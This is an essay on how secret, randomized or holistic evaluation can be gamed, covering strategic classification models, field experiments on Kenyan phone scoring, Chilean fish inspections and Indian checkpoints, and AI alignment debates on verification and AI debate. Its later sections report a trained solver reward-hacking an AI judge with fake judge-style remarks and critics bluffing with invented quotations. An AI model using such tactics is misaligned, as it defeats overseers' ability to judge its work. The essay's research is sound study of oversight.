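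A more realistic simulation used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a lending website, and six features that borrowers could change, such as their available credit. When the robust rule was public, it was about as accurate as an ordinary rule was with borrowers who changed nothing. Secrecy reduced its accuracy by about 9 points when borrowers saw few examples, and by about 4 points even when they saw 4,096. The loan data were real, but Ghalme and colleagues simulated the borrowers' responses and counted borrowers as creditworthy if Prosper's system had graded them as low risks, not if they had repaid.

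This is good evidence that secrecy can make an evaluator less accurate, but it doesn't show that secret rules are easier to game. The price of opacity measures lost accuracy, and much of that loss comes from honest borrowers who missed a threshold the evaluator had raised to stop gamers. With 1,024 examples, most simulated borrowers changed their features in the right direction, but many didn't change them enough to pass. Learning only the direction may not help someone who has to reach a pass mark, though it can immediately help someone who is scored out of a hundred.

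### Hidden rules that change

The evaluator may also revise its rule as it goes along. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, compare an evaluator that publishes each new rule with one that hides it, so that applicants have to rely on past rules. Applicants respond to a weighted average of those rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it. Hiding the current rule can multiply the guaranteed limit on mistakes by as much as

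k_in / (1 − γ),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here k_in is the largest number of different true profiles that applicants could disguise as one and the same profile. With long memories and a γ of 0.9, applicants give the latest past rule a tenth of the total weight, and 1/(1 − γ) is 10. Shao and colleagues proved that some cases make the factor of 1/(1 − γ) unavoidable and others make k_in unavoidable.

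An evaluator that hides its rule makes more mistakes partly because it learns less from them. When the rule is published, applicants who can't get in don't change their features, so the evaluator sees the true features of anyone it wrongly rejects. When the rule is hidden, those applicants may have changed their features to satisfy an old rule. However, these limits describe the worst case, and they assume that the evaluator never randomizes and that some available rule would make no mistakes if applicants knew it. An ordinary organization that hides its rule might do much better.

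### Randomized rules

Randomness can deter gaming even when applicants know all the probabilities. In the example with scores from 1 to 100, an evaluator could accept a third of applicants who score 49, two thirds of those who score 50, and everyone who scores 51 or more. One more point then adds at most a third to an applicant's probability of acceptance. That at most offsets the burden of gaining the point, so nobody benefits from inflating a score.

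With one applicant at each score, this rule makes two thirds of a mistake on average, whereas the published pass mark of 52 makes none. But under the pass mark, the qualified applicants with 50 and 51 together spend as much on inflating their scores as one acceptance is worth. Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus such costs, and the random rule is more efficient. In other examples, they found that randomness improved accuracy itself. Geary and Gouk (2025) report in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* that the best randomized rule is never less accurate than the best deterministic rule and is sometimes more accurate.

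As with Bentham's examination, the benefit comes from deliberate randomness, not from a judge's inconsistency. The evaluator also has to stick to the random rule. Once nobody has inflated a score, it would do better to accept exactly those with 50 or more, and applicants who expect this will go back to inflating. The law may also require identical decisions for identical applicants. Braverman and Garg suggest that giving the evaluator noisier information may be easier, since it can't then ignore the noise. In some of their examples, noisier information made decisions more accurate and more equal between groups that differ in how easily they can game the score.

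Hiding which rule was randomly drawn doesn't necessarily help the evaluator either. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) studied an evaluator that faces a long series of applicants chosen by an adversary. If each applicant sees which rule was drawn before responding, the evaluator's error rate can approach that of the best fixed rule. If applicants know only the probabilities when they respond, in some cases the error rate never approaches that level.

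Partial disclosure does better in the model in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026). The evaluator announces several possible rules and privately chooses one, like an employer who says that an interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Applicants assume the worst, so they prepare only if they can satisfy every rule without too much effort. In an artificial test, accuracy was 88.4 percent with one announced rule, 94.5 percent with two and 99.2 percent with three. Across the paper's experiments, the best results typically came with less than the maximum ambiguity.

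However, in that test the evaluator's real rule was fixed, and the other two served only to deter applicants. Applicants who could study past verdicts would eventually discover which rule was real and ignore the others. The value of secrecy therefore depends on what applicants are assumed to know. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) reviews several models of partly informed applicants and finds that none has become standard.

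### The dilemma of consistency

A judge consistent enough to be useful is also consistent enough for others to learn, because the noise that hides a bias also hides quality. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the correlation between verdict and quality, ignoring bias, is 1/√(1 + σ²). Detecting a trick that raises the verdict by 0.1 takes about 770σ² verdicts on each version, with and without the trick.

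| Standard deviation of noise | Correlation of verdict with quality | Verdicts needed on each version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 190 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 770 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 6,900 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 77,000 |

The noise would need a standard deviation of about 25 to hide this trick from a platform with a million ratings. The correlation between verdict and quality would then be about 0.04, so relying on the verdicts would be little better than choosing at random. Noise is a poor defense because the organization usually has to act on single verdicts, while the learner can average over many.

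The dilemma applies only to judges with a stable bias. Verdicts also carry information about Q, so people who study them may learn to do better work. In one of Podimata's examples, a college applicant responds to the admissions rule by studying more. If a judge had no bias that was easier to satisfy than quality, learning what she rewards would do no harm.

### Few verdicts, rotating judges and moving standards

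Some judges give too few verdicts for the dilemma to matter much. A committee that awards one prize a year would need many centuries to reveal a bias worth 0.1. This scarcity is probably human judgment's best protection, but it disappears as judgments become frequent. Market vendors in Chile, for example, learned the pattern of frequent inspections. Scarcity also protects less if judges share biases, because one judge's verdicts then help people predict another's. An applicant with five interviews can use advice from people who have faced hundreds of other interviewers, and an AI developer can train a model to imitate human judges and practice on the model.

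Rotating the judges protects against biases that differ between judges. If half of them add 0.2 for a trick and the other half subtract 0.2, someone who doesn't know which judge they will get gains nothing from the trick on average. But rotation doesn't remove a bias that most judges have. Suppose a trick adds 0.1 on average and its effect varies between judges with a standard deviation of 0.2. If every verdict comes from a different judge, the learner needs about 780 verdicts on each version instead of 770. Rotation also fails if people can find out who will judge them and prepare for that judge.

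A judge can also change her standards before anyone has learned them. Sixty teachers who each write one report a year would need about 26 years to collect the 1,540 verdicts required for a trick worth 0.1, and few head teachers keep the same tastes for that long. A platform with a million ratings a year would collect them in about half a day. Changing standards also helps only if the change affects the bias being exploited. A reader who decides to care more about arithmetic this year may be just as fond of struggling pupils as before. If standards change often, people who want to do good work can't tell what the judge now considers good. In Shao and colleagues' model, applicants aim at standards that the evaluator has already abandoned, and the evaluator makes more mistakes as a result.

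Finally, the people a judge evaluates may be unable to pool what they know, perhaps because they are competitors or the verdicts are confidential. But a coach who sees many clients' results can do the pooling for them. Ghalme and colleagues mention OpenSCHUFA, a campaign that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret formula of the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. The campaign shows that people will try to pool their verdicts, but not that they will succeed. SCHUFA has since disclosed a new score based on twelve criteria, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (2026), but ntv's *Bericht* (2026) describes investigations that found the company still uses other scores that consumers cannot see.

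When people can't easily pool their results, secrecy favors those with good connections. Ghalme and colleagues used Prosper's social network to simulate borrowers who could see only the results of their contacts and their contacts' contacts. One borrower would have been approved with her original application. But almost all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and was refused too.

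## Whether judging work is easier than producing it

Secrecy protects a judge only where she makes mistakes. Someone who checks completed sudoku grids can publish her rule, because a contestant who knows it still has to solve the puzzle. The retired head teacher is more vulnerable because she is fond of struggling pupils, and returning marks without comments only delays teachers in discovering this.

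A judge only needs to be right about work that people can produce. A bank clerk who would accept a perfect forgery loses nothing until somebody learns to make one. More capable optimizers can produce more of the work that a judge would get wrong, so the value of opaque standards depends on how well she can judge work that she could not have done herself.

When people want the work for its own sake, as with a proof or a bridge, a judge who makes no mistakes doesn't need to hide how she judges it. An examiner with an answer key never passes a wrong answer either, but she has to hide the key because the answers matter to her only as evidence of what candidates know.

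### The case that judges have the advantage

Much of the argument about this comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Alignment researchers expect to supervise systems that are better than they are at some kinds of work, which seems feasible only if checking the work is easier than doing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay about OpenAI's research, Leike (2022) argued that it usually is. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match that few of them could play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. Employers spend far less time assessing work than their staff spend doing it. Leike wrote that if these assessments were uninformative, promotions and dismissals would be essentially random, and firms that didn't assess work should be outcompeting the rest.

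His most precise evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that tested how far its reviewing committees agreed. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it between them. Committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time, while two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree about 63 percent of the time. The committees therefore did somewhat better than chance in about a hundredth of the time spent writing the paper. But agreement is weak evidence that a committee is hard to game, because reviewers who share a bias, such as a liking for fashionable topics, will also agree more.

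In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote that in practical research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted that people could check an AI system's contributions to alignment research. But Christiano conceded that there is probably no reward function he would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimize as hard as possible. He was most hopeful about training in which the source of rewards gets smarter along with the system it rewards, so he did not expect a judge who never improves to keep the advantage.

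Computer science supplies the standard analogy. NP is, roughly, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly (the conjecture that P ≠ NP). *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) uses factoring as an example. Nobody knows a practical way to recover two 1,000-digit primes from their product, but anyone who is given the primes can confirm them in a split second.

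Some work, unlike factoring, is no easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei (2025) orders tasks by how hard they are to check relative to doing them. Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He gives five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the verdict closely tracks quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

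Annual reports from teachers meet hardly any of these conditions. This is typical, because organizations tend to use holistic judgment where nobody has managed to write down an easy and reliable check. The clearest examples of easy evaluation, such as checking solutions to sudoku and factoring problems, use explicit metrics. They show that some explicit metrics are nearly impossible to game, but we can learn little from them about how people judge essays by impression.

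Wei's law also applies to gaming. If training can optimize whatever a verifier rewards, it can also exploit the verifier's errors, so a fast and scalable judge whose verdicts track quality only loosely is easy to game. Wei notes that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes checking a competition problem trivial, and good test cases save a reviewer from reading code line by line. However, a programmer who has seen the test cases can write code that passes them and fails on everything else, so the test cases need to stay secret.

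### Claims that have no short proof

Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, objected that the analogy with NP is circular. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so even if P ≠ NP, it follows at most that checking is easier than solving for problems of that kind. His counterexample is writing a computer program that eventually stops, which is trivial, although no general procedure can determine for every program whether it stops.

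Several commenters on the post pointed out that the comparison is a little unfair, because the producer can choose an easy program while the checker has to handle any program someone might submit. The checker can avoid this problem by rejecting anything that comes without an explanation she can follow. One commenter gave the example of a large number that is the product of two primes. The checker can't practically confirm this from the number alone, but a producer who made it by multiplying two primes can include them. In response to a similar worry, Leike said that reviewers should reject code that relies on a number being prime if the AI system that wrote it can't offer evidence that the number is prime.

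A judge who follows this policy will reject some good work, because people and programs can be right without being able to show why. A master craftsman whose skill is tacit would fare badly under it. The policy also works only for claims that have a short proof, and many of the claims that matter most to a judge don't. Someone can prove that a report contains an invented pupil by comparing one name with the school roll, but to prove that it contains no inventions they would have to check everything in it. One commenter compared this to the class co-NP, in which "no" answers have short proofs, and gave the example of a plan with no hidden message, where the absence of a message is hard to confirm even for someone who can see the plan.

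A dishonest producer can concentrate on hiding one defect, while the judge has to spread her effort over the whole work. Suppose a report makes 200 factual statements, one of them false, and a busy reader checks ten at random. She has a 5 percent chance of finding the false one. If ten are false, she has about a 41 percent chance of finding at least one. Evaluating the report might still be easier than producing it, since checking all 200 statements could take less time than the research did, but that doesn't help a reader who only has time to check ten.

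The commenters disagreed about whether a judge needs to catch everything. One argued that people find reviewing papers easy only because nobody expects them to find every error, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Another replied that a reasonable chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work. For example, a 5 percent chance deters a producer who cares only about the average outcome if the penalty is more than 19 times the gain from a false statement. This can deter offenses such as inventing a struggling pupil, for which a school district can dismiss a teacher. It doesn't deter flattery and padding, because the district could hardly dismiss a teacher for opening with a description of a real pupil.

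Leike listed his own exceptions to the claim that judging work is easier than producing it. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether scrambled data is an encrypted picture of one. He also warned that work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. Go programs that play better than any human still lose to simple exploits. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training an AI model can plant a backdoor in it, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will miss it. He thought that rewriting code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it if reviewers dare not run it because it may be malicious. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he narrowed the claim to academic research, including alignment research.

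Wentworth later traced much of his disagreement with Christiano to this question. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guessed that Christiano believes checking solutions is generally easy, which is a stronger claim than saying that checking is easier than finding them. The difference affects how easily judges can be gamed. If a paper takes 1,000 hours to write and 100 hours to check properly, a committee that spends 12 hours on it will miss a good deal, even though checking is ten times easier than writing.

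### One correct candidate in a hundred

Even a judge who is usually right can accept mostly bad work. Suppose one in 100 candidate solutions is correct, and the judge accepts 95 percent of correct solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, she accepts 95 of the 100 correct ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only about 16 percent of the 590 solutions she accepts are correct.

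If half of the candidates were correct, 95 percent of those she accepted would be correct too. The same judge can therefore be excellent on an easy task but poor on a hard one. Judging is supposed to have its greatest advantage over producing on hard tasks, but correct solutions to those tasks are rare, so the judge also has to be far more reliable.

A producer can exploit this without knowing anything about her. If he submits random candidates until she accepts one, he will need about 17 attempts on average, and the accepted solution will be wrong 84 percent of the time. If he learns from her verdicts which kinds of wrong solution she tends to accept, and submits more of those, her false positive rate (the share of wrong solutions she accepts) will rise.

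| Share of wrong solutions accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 20% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 1.9% |

The judge is as careful in the lower rows as in the upper ones, but she faces a different mix of wrong solutions, which her verdicts helped to select. A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier proposal to use AI systems for alignment research, raised the objection that choosing research that looks promising to human reviewers also rewards research that fools them. An error rate measured on ordinary work is therefore a poor guide to the rate once people or systems optimize for the judge's approval. Experiments with models trained on human approval have found that the rate can rise.

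A second judge helps only if the two judges make different mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 solutions are correct, and each judge is wrong about 5 percent of the correct solutions and 5 percent of the wrong ones. If a solution has to pass both judges and their errors are independent, they accept about 90 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones, so 78 percent of what they accept is correct. If both make the same mistakes, the figure is 16 percent, the same as with one judge.

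The example leaves out that learning from verdicts can also make correct solutions more common. If training raised their share from 1 percent to 70 percent, then 82 percent of accepted solutions would be correct even if the judge accepted half of the wrong ones. Whether a producer learns to do the work or to fool the judge depends on which is easier, and this may change during training.

### Human judges with AI advisers

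A judge who can't find a flaw herself may still recognize it when somebody points it out. One commenter on Wentworth's post noted that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but quite easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. Leike reported that an AI model's critiques helped people find 50 percent more flaws than they did unaided, although the model was not better than humans and the task was not hard for them.

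Debate takes the idea further. In the version that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides who is right. The hope is that a false argument is harder to defend than to expose. This may fail when refuting a claim takes much more work than making it. For example, anyone can claim that a large number is prime, but refuting this by ordinary means requires finding a divisor. Leike replied that people can learn to trust statistical tests for primes, but admitted that other cases may have no such remedy.

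Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on human judges. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In 448 sessions, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In another 448 sessions, a single copy argued for an answer that was right about half the time. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with a single copy. The advantage of debate was clear among judges with mainstream views, but among skeptical judges it was small enough to be due to chance.

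The sessions with a lone adviser show how a persuasive producer affects a judge's error rates. When the adviser argued for the right answer, the share of judges who favored that answer rose from 62 to 84 percent (calculated from Rahman and colleagues' results). When it argued for the wrong answer, the share who favored the wrong answer rose from 39 to 63 percent. The adviser therefore moved judges toward wrong answers about as effectively as toward right ones, and the final false positive rate of 63 percent is far above the 5 percent in the example. Only about half of the judges who started with the right answer kept it after an adviser argued for the wrong one. With debate, judges chose the wrong side in 30 percent of sessions, which is much better but still not safe.

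*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in larger experiments, with 507 people. Each person judged a single case about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, limited to 100 words a turn. Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate but did not improve with a lone adviser (51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after). Every question had two possible answers, so people who read a debate ended up only modestly better than chance. They had also started ten points lower than people with a lone adviser, which left them more room to improve.

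The best human result came from weighted group votes, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions the debaters had not discussed, but that gain, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was not statistically significant.

### AI judges, and critics who learn to fool them

Results with AI judges are more mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 percent when it was given no prior belief to hold. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though this drop may be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges reached 69.8 percent with debate, about the same as their human judges, and 78.5 percent when given human-like personas. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which did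 not train the debaters, found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

None of these experiments let the debaters learn from the verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, but with an AI judge rather than human judges. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking is the usual machine-learning term for gaming by a trained model.) They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was right, and its verdicts were the only guide to correctness in training. The judge never changed, and the researchers used the true answers only to monitor the training.

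With no critic, accuracy on problems kept out of training rose to a peak of 72.6 percent, then fell while the rewards kept rising. The solver had begun to insert remarks written as if they came from the judge, and by 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained them. It also declared problems flawed and used an authoritative tone. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Nobody had told the solver about these weaknesses in the judge, and the judge's designers had not written them down. The researchers averaged eight votes from the judge on each solution, which would have reduced noise but not any stable bias.

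The same experiment partly supports the claim that judging work is easier than producing it. The judge could solve only about 67 percent of the held-out problems on its own, yet training on its verdicts produced a solver that did better. However, nobody without the true answers would have known when to stop training.

In the debate version, a second copy of the solver criticized each solution before the judge voted, and earned whatever share of the votes the solver lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and held up through much more training. Using the true answers as the reward gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap to that result. More importantly, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for longer.

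Kenton and colleagues also tried a judge that could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than fifty words, roughly like a reader in a hurry. Without a critic, solvers learned to game this judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver answer the critic helped more, bringing accuracy close to that of the stronger judge with a critic. But the critic now relied on bluffs, including made-up quotations from the solution, and the hurried judge often believed them when the solver could not reply. Other aids failed, and asking the judge to compare two solutions instead of assessing one led to faster gaming than no aid at all.

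A critic that learns from the judge's verdicts is also an optimizer, and it can game the judge by making good work look bad. In the earlier example of 10,000 candidates, of which 100 are correct, suppose a critic lowers the share of wrong solutions the judge accepts from 5 to 1 percent, but its unfair objections also lower the share of correct ones she accepts from 95 to 80 percent. She now accepts 80 correct solutions and 99 wrong ones, so 45 percent of what she accepts is correct, up from 16 percent. The critic is worth using unless the correct solutions it leads her to reject are especially valuable or it keeps getting better at unfair objections.

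In Kenton and colleagues' early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer comments because the judge tended to favor length, and it soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably end this way unless designers restrict the players. They penalized critiques that ran over a word limit, which stopped the critic from winning almost every time but left it less room to explain subtle errors. So the judge's protection came partly from an explicit metric, aimed at a bias the researchers had already noticed.

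## Field experiments that varied secrecy and predictability

Much of the argument about secrecy and randomness relies on mathematical models and simulated applicants, but economists have also run large field experiments. In Kenya they varied how much people knew about a scoring rule, and in Chile and India they varied how easily people could predict an inspection. None of the three experiments compared holistic judgment with an explicit metric. The Kenyan experiment used an algorithm to score people, while fish inspectors in Chile and police in India enforced a written law.

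### Paying phone users in Kenya to look like high earners

Many Kenyans borrow through phone apps that score applicants by how they use their phones. Lenders keep the scoring rules secret, but people can still learn about them from the lenders' decisions. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes a 2015 case in which a swindler used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, worked out its algorithm, and took $30,000 in a day.

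Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans themselves, so they built an app that paid people for using their phones like a particular type of person. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of each owner's phone use, such as how many calls they made, and offered a new reward each week.

The researchers first measured how hard each behavior was to fake. In some weeks, the app paid everyone the same amount however they used their phones. In others it paid a randomly chosen rate for a single behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 cents) for every incoming call. The researchers assumed that changing a behavior by d units a week costs a person ½cd² cents in money and effort, so that each further unit costs more than the last. Someone who earns β cents per unit then does best by choosing

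d = β / c.

The estimate of c was about 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. At a rate of 1 cent each, a typical participant would send about 29 extra texts a week but make only about two extra calls. The online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) lists estimates for dozens of behaviors, and the table converts some of them into the cost of ten extra units a week.

| Behavior | Cost of ten more a week |
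|---|---|
| Texts sent | 2 cents |
| Texts received | 2 cents |
| Calls made | 24 cents |
| Calls received | 56 cents |
| Texts sent on the day with the fewest texts | $1.52 |
| Different people who send you a text | $3.02 |

Complex behaviors were generally harder to fake than simple counts. One likely reason is that doing more of something raises a count but may not change a pattern. If someone sends ten texts every weekday, sending two more each day adds ten to the weekly total but leaves the standard deviation between days at zero. Sending all ten extra texts on Friday would raise it to 4. According to the estimates, that increase would cost about $2.25, although ten extra texts cost only 2 cents, so most of the difficulty was probably in knowing what to do. The appendix describes this behavior loosely, as whether the number of texts "varies a lot weekday to weekday", and few people could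 work out from this how to spread their texts.

The largest cost estimates are implausible. By one estimate, lengthening one's average call by one second would cost more than $15,000. Anyone can talk for a second longer, so the figure means that participants hardly responded to the reward tied to call length. The estimation method also raises cost estimates when the data show little response.

### The cost of disclosing the rule

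In the last part of the experiment, the app paid people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if their phone use resembled that of, say, a high earner or someone who did well on an intelligence test. Each payment rule used at most three behaviors. The standard rule for income paid about 301 shillings, plus 0.625 for each call made and 0.065 for each text received, minus 0.395 for each text sent.

The researchers randomly assigned how much participants knew. Some learned only which characteristic the app would reward and how much they could earn. Others also saw the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders for trying out different amounts of phone use. To limit learning from earlier weeks, the researchers never gave participants a secret rule for a characteristic whose formula those participants had already seen.

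When people had to guess the formula, 61 percent of the estimated changes in their behavior went against what it rewarded. When people could see the formula, 75 percent of the changes went in the rewarded direction. For instance, when the formula was secret, people who were trying to look like high earners seem to have sent more texts, which lowered their pay, though this estimate is imprecise.

Björkegren and colleagues measured performance by the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their actual characteristics. (The measure is the root mean squared error, and the figures below combine all the characteristics.)

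| Rule | Phone use earns nothing | Rule secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.66 | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Designed to withstand manipulation | $3.74 | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rules worsened their performance by 23 percent (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Björkegren and colleagues report a loss of 9.3 percent (standard error 4.2 points) for the robust rules, which were designed to withstand manipulation. This figure compares the disclosed robust rules with the secret standard ones, so it measures the loss to an organization that publishes its rules and redesigns them at the same time. The robust rules performed about 11 percent worse when disclosed than when secret.

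To design a robust rule, the researchers predicted how people would change their behavior under each possible formula and chose the formula that would be most accurate after those changes. People differ in how easily they can manipulate their phone use, so the designer can't correct for gaming by subtracting the same number of texts from everyone. Ranked by this ability, people at the 90th percentile found manipulation twice as easy as those at the 10th, so a rule that relies on texts partly measures who is good at gaming it. The robust rule for income therefore cut the penalty for each text sent from 0.395 to 0.107 shillings and added a similar penalty for evening texts. It cut the reward for calls much less, from 0.625 to 0.542.

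Secrecy protected even the standard rules well, keeping their error only about 3 percent higher than in weeks when phone use earned nothing. It also helped the robust rules, whereas in the loan simulations that measured how opacity affects accuracy, it made a robust rule less accurate. The difference may come from the form of the reward. Payments in Kenya rose smoothly with the score, so honest people couldn't lose the whole reward by narrowly missing a pass mark.

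However, participants had little chance to learn a secret rule, because they received only one payment a week and the challenges changed at random. The algorithm made no random errors, so someone who knew which three behaviors counted could in principle have worked out the formula from four payments, but finding those three among more than 1,000 was hard. By contrast, the swindler with 30 SIM cards had months to work out a rule. The rules were also weak predictors even before anyone tried to game them, since phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income or intelligence scores.

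Companies often keep their rules secret and regularly retrain them on recent behavior. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with the Kenyan estimates for income and intelligence. After about four rounds, the retrained rule performed nearly as well as the robust rule, but its performance then declined. When the target was intelligence, it eventually fell below its starting level. Each new rule was fitted to behavior that people had changed to game the previous rule, and people then responded to the new rule instead.

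### Inspections of fish markets in Chile

The scammer benefited from repeated contact with the lender, which the Kenyan experiment mostly prevented. An experiment in Chile followed people as they learned about their judges through repeated contact. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) randomized how the national fisheries service enforced the ban in 2015.

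The sample was 106 circuits, groups of vendors who move together between street markets on set days of the week. The researchers assigned 83 circuits to inspections and left 23 without them. Vendors caught selling hake lost the fish and were fined $200, about two weeks' earnings. In 39 of the inspected circuits, inspectors followed a regular schedule, such as the same mornings every week. In the other 44, the researchers varied the days at random. They also had inspectors visit 49 of the circuits once a week and the other 34 more often, typically twice a week. The inspectors did not know about the experiment.

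Official records of fines would not have included vendors who fooled the inspectors, so 29 assistants posed as shoppers and tried to buy hake, making about 900 visits to stalls during the ban. The table compares circuits that had inspections with circuits where the researchers did not intervene at all.

| Type of inspection | Change in share of stalls selling hake (percentage points) | Standard error |
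|---|---|---|
| Predictable days | −6 | 8 |
| Unpredictable days | −19 | 9 |
| Once a week | −16 | 9 |
| More than once a week | −7 | 10 |

The difference between predictable and unpredictable schedules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). The difference between inspection frequencies may well be due to chance (p = 0.28), so these figures alone are weak evidence for Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's conclusion that frequent inspections work less well.

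Predictable inspections seem to have failed mainly because vendors sold hake when and where they expected no inspector. The same vendor was more likely to sell it at markets and on weekdays that hadn't been inspected before. This comparison wasn't randomized, because the fisheries service chose which of a circuit's markets to visit. Unpredictable inspections made selling hake risky at every market. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, this deters even vendors who don't mind risk, whereas the coin toss worked because a risk-averse technician hedged. But if there are too few inspections to deter sales everywhere, concentrating them on one market works better in the model.

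Vendors also learned to pass inspections. Some hid their hake, often in a cooler behind their price board, and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban, although many told the undercover shoppers it was fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits used one of these tactics, as did nearly all of those inspected four or more times. After inspections began, the shoppers found neither tactic in uninspected circuits more than 10 kilometers from any inspected one.

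The researchers had not anticipated that vendors would claim their fish was frozen. The law also banned the sale of frozen hake, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors who made this claim. This bias was stable, though no written rule mentioned it, and vendors exploited it within a month. The inspectors' discretion therefore created a loophole that strict enforcement would have closed.

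A numerical example shows why more frequent inspections could backfire. Suppose a vendor makes $10 a day from selling hake and risks a $200 fine. If she displays it openly, she will stop once she thinks the chance of an inspection is above 5 percent. Now suppose she learns a trick that costs her $1 a day and lets her escape the fine in 70 percent of inspections. She will then sell as long as she thinks the chance is below

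(10 − 1) / (200 × 0.3) = 15 percent.

Each visit raises a vendor's estimate of the chance of an inspection, which discourages her, but it also teaches her how inspectors behave. In the researchers' simulations, frequent inspections worked better than infrequent ones at first, worse for a while, and better again in the long run, once vendors had learned all they could. Any harm from frequent inspection may therefore be temporary. The week-by-week figures fit the model. The two frequencies had similar effects early in September, and frequently inspected vendors were selling more hake than the others by the end. But Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak did not specify their tests of the learning model in advance.

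They also tested letters, flyers and posters that asked consumers not to buy hake in September. In circuits with this campaign and no inspections, the share of stalls selling hake fell by 13 percentage points, and the shoppers found no hiding or freezing. The campaign reduced what vendors could gain from selling hake, and they had no inspections to evade. The Chilean government later expanded the campaign.

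### Drunk-driving checkpoints in India

Drunk drivers have to avoid checkpoints because a breathalyzer is harder to fool than a fish inspector. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2024), Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues studied how quickly drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan learn to do this. Police there had rarely tested drivers for alcohol. Surveyors visited police stations in the control group on 925 nights and saw a checkpoint on only seven.

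The experiment covered 40 police stations in 2010 and 183 in 2011. Before the random assignment, each station's chief chose the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Stations in the fixed group always held their checkpoints at the best of the three places and, as far as possible, on the best day of the week. Stations in the rotating group moved their checkpoints at random among the three places and varied the days. The researchers also randomized the number of checkpoints, from one to three a week, and the length of the campaign, from one to three months.

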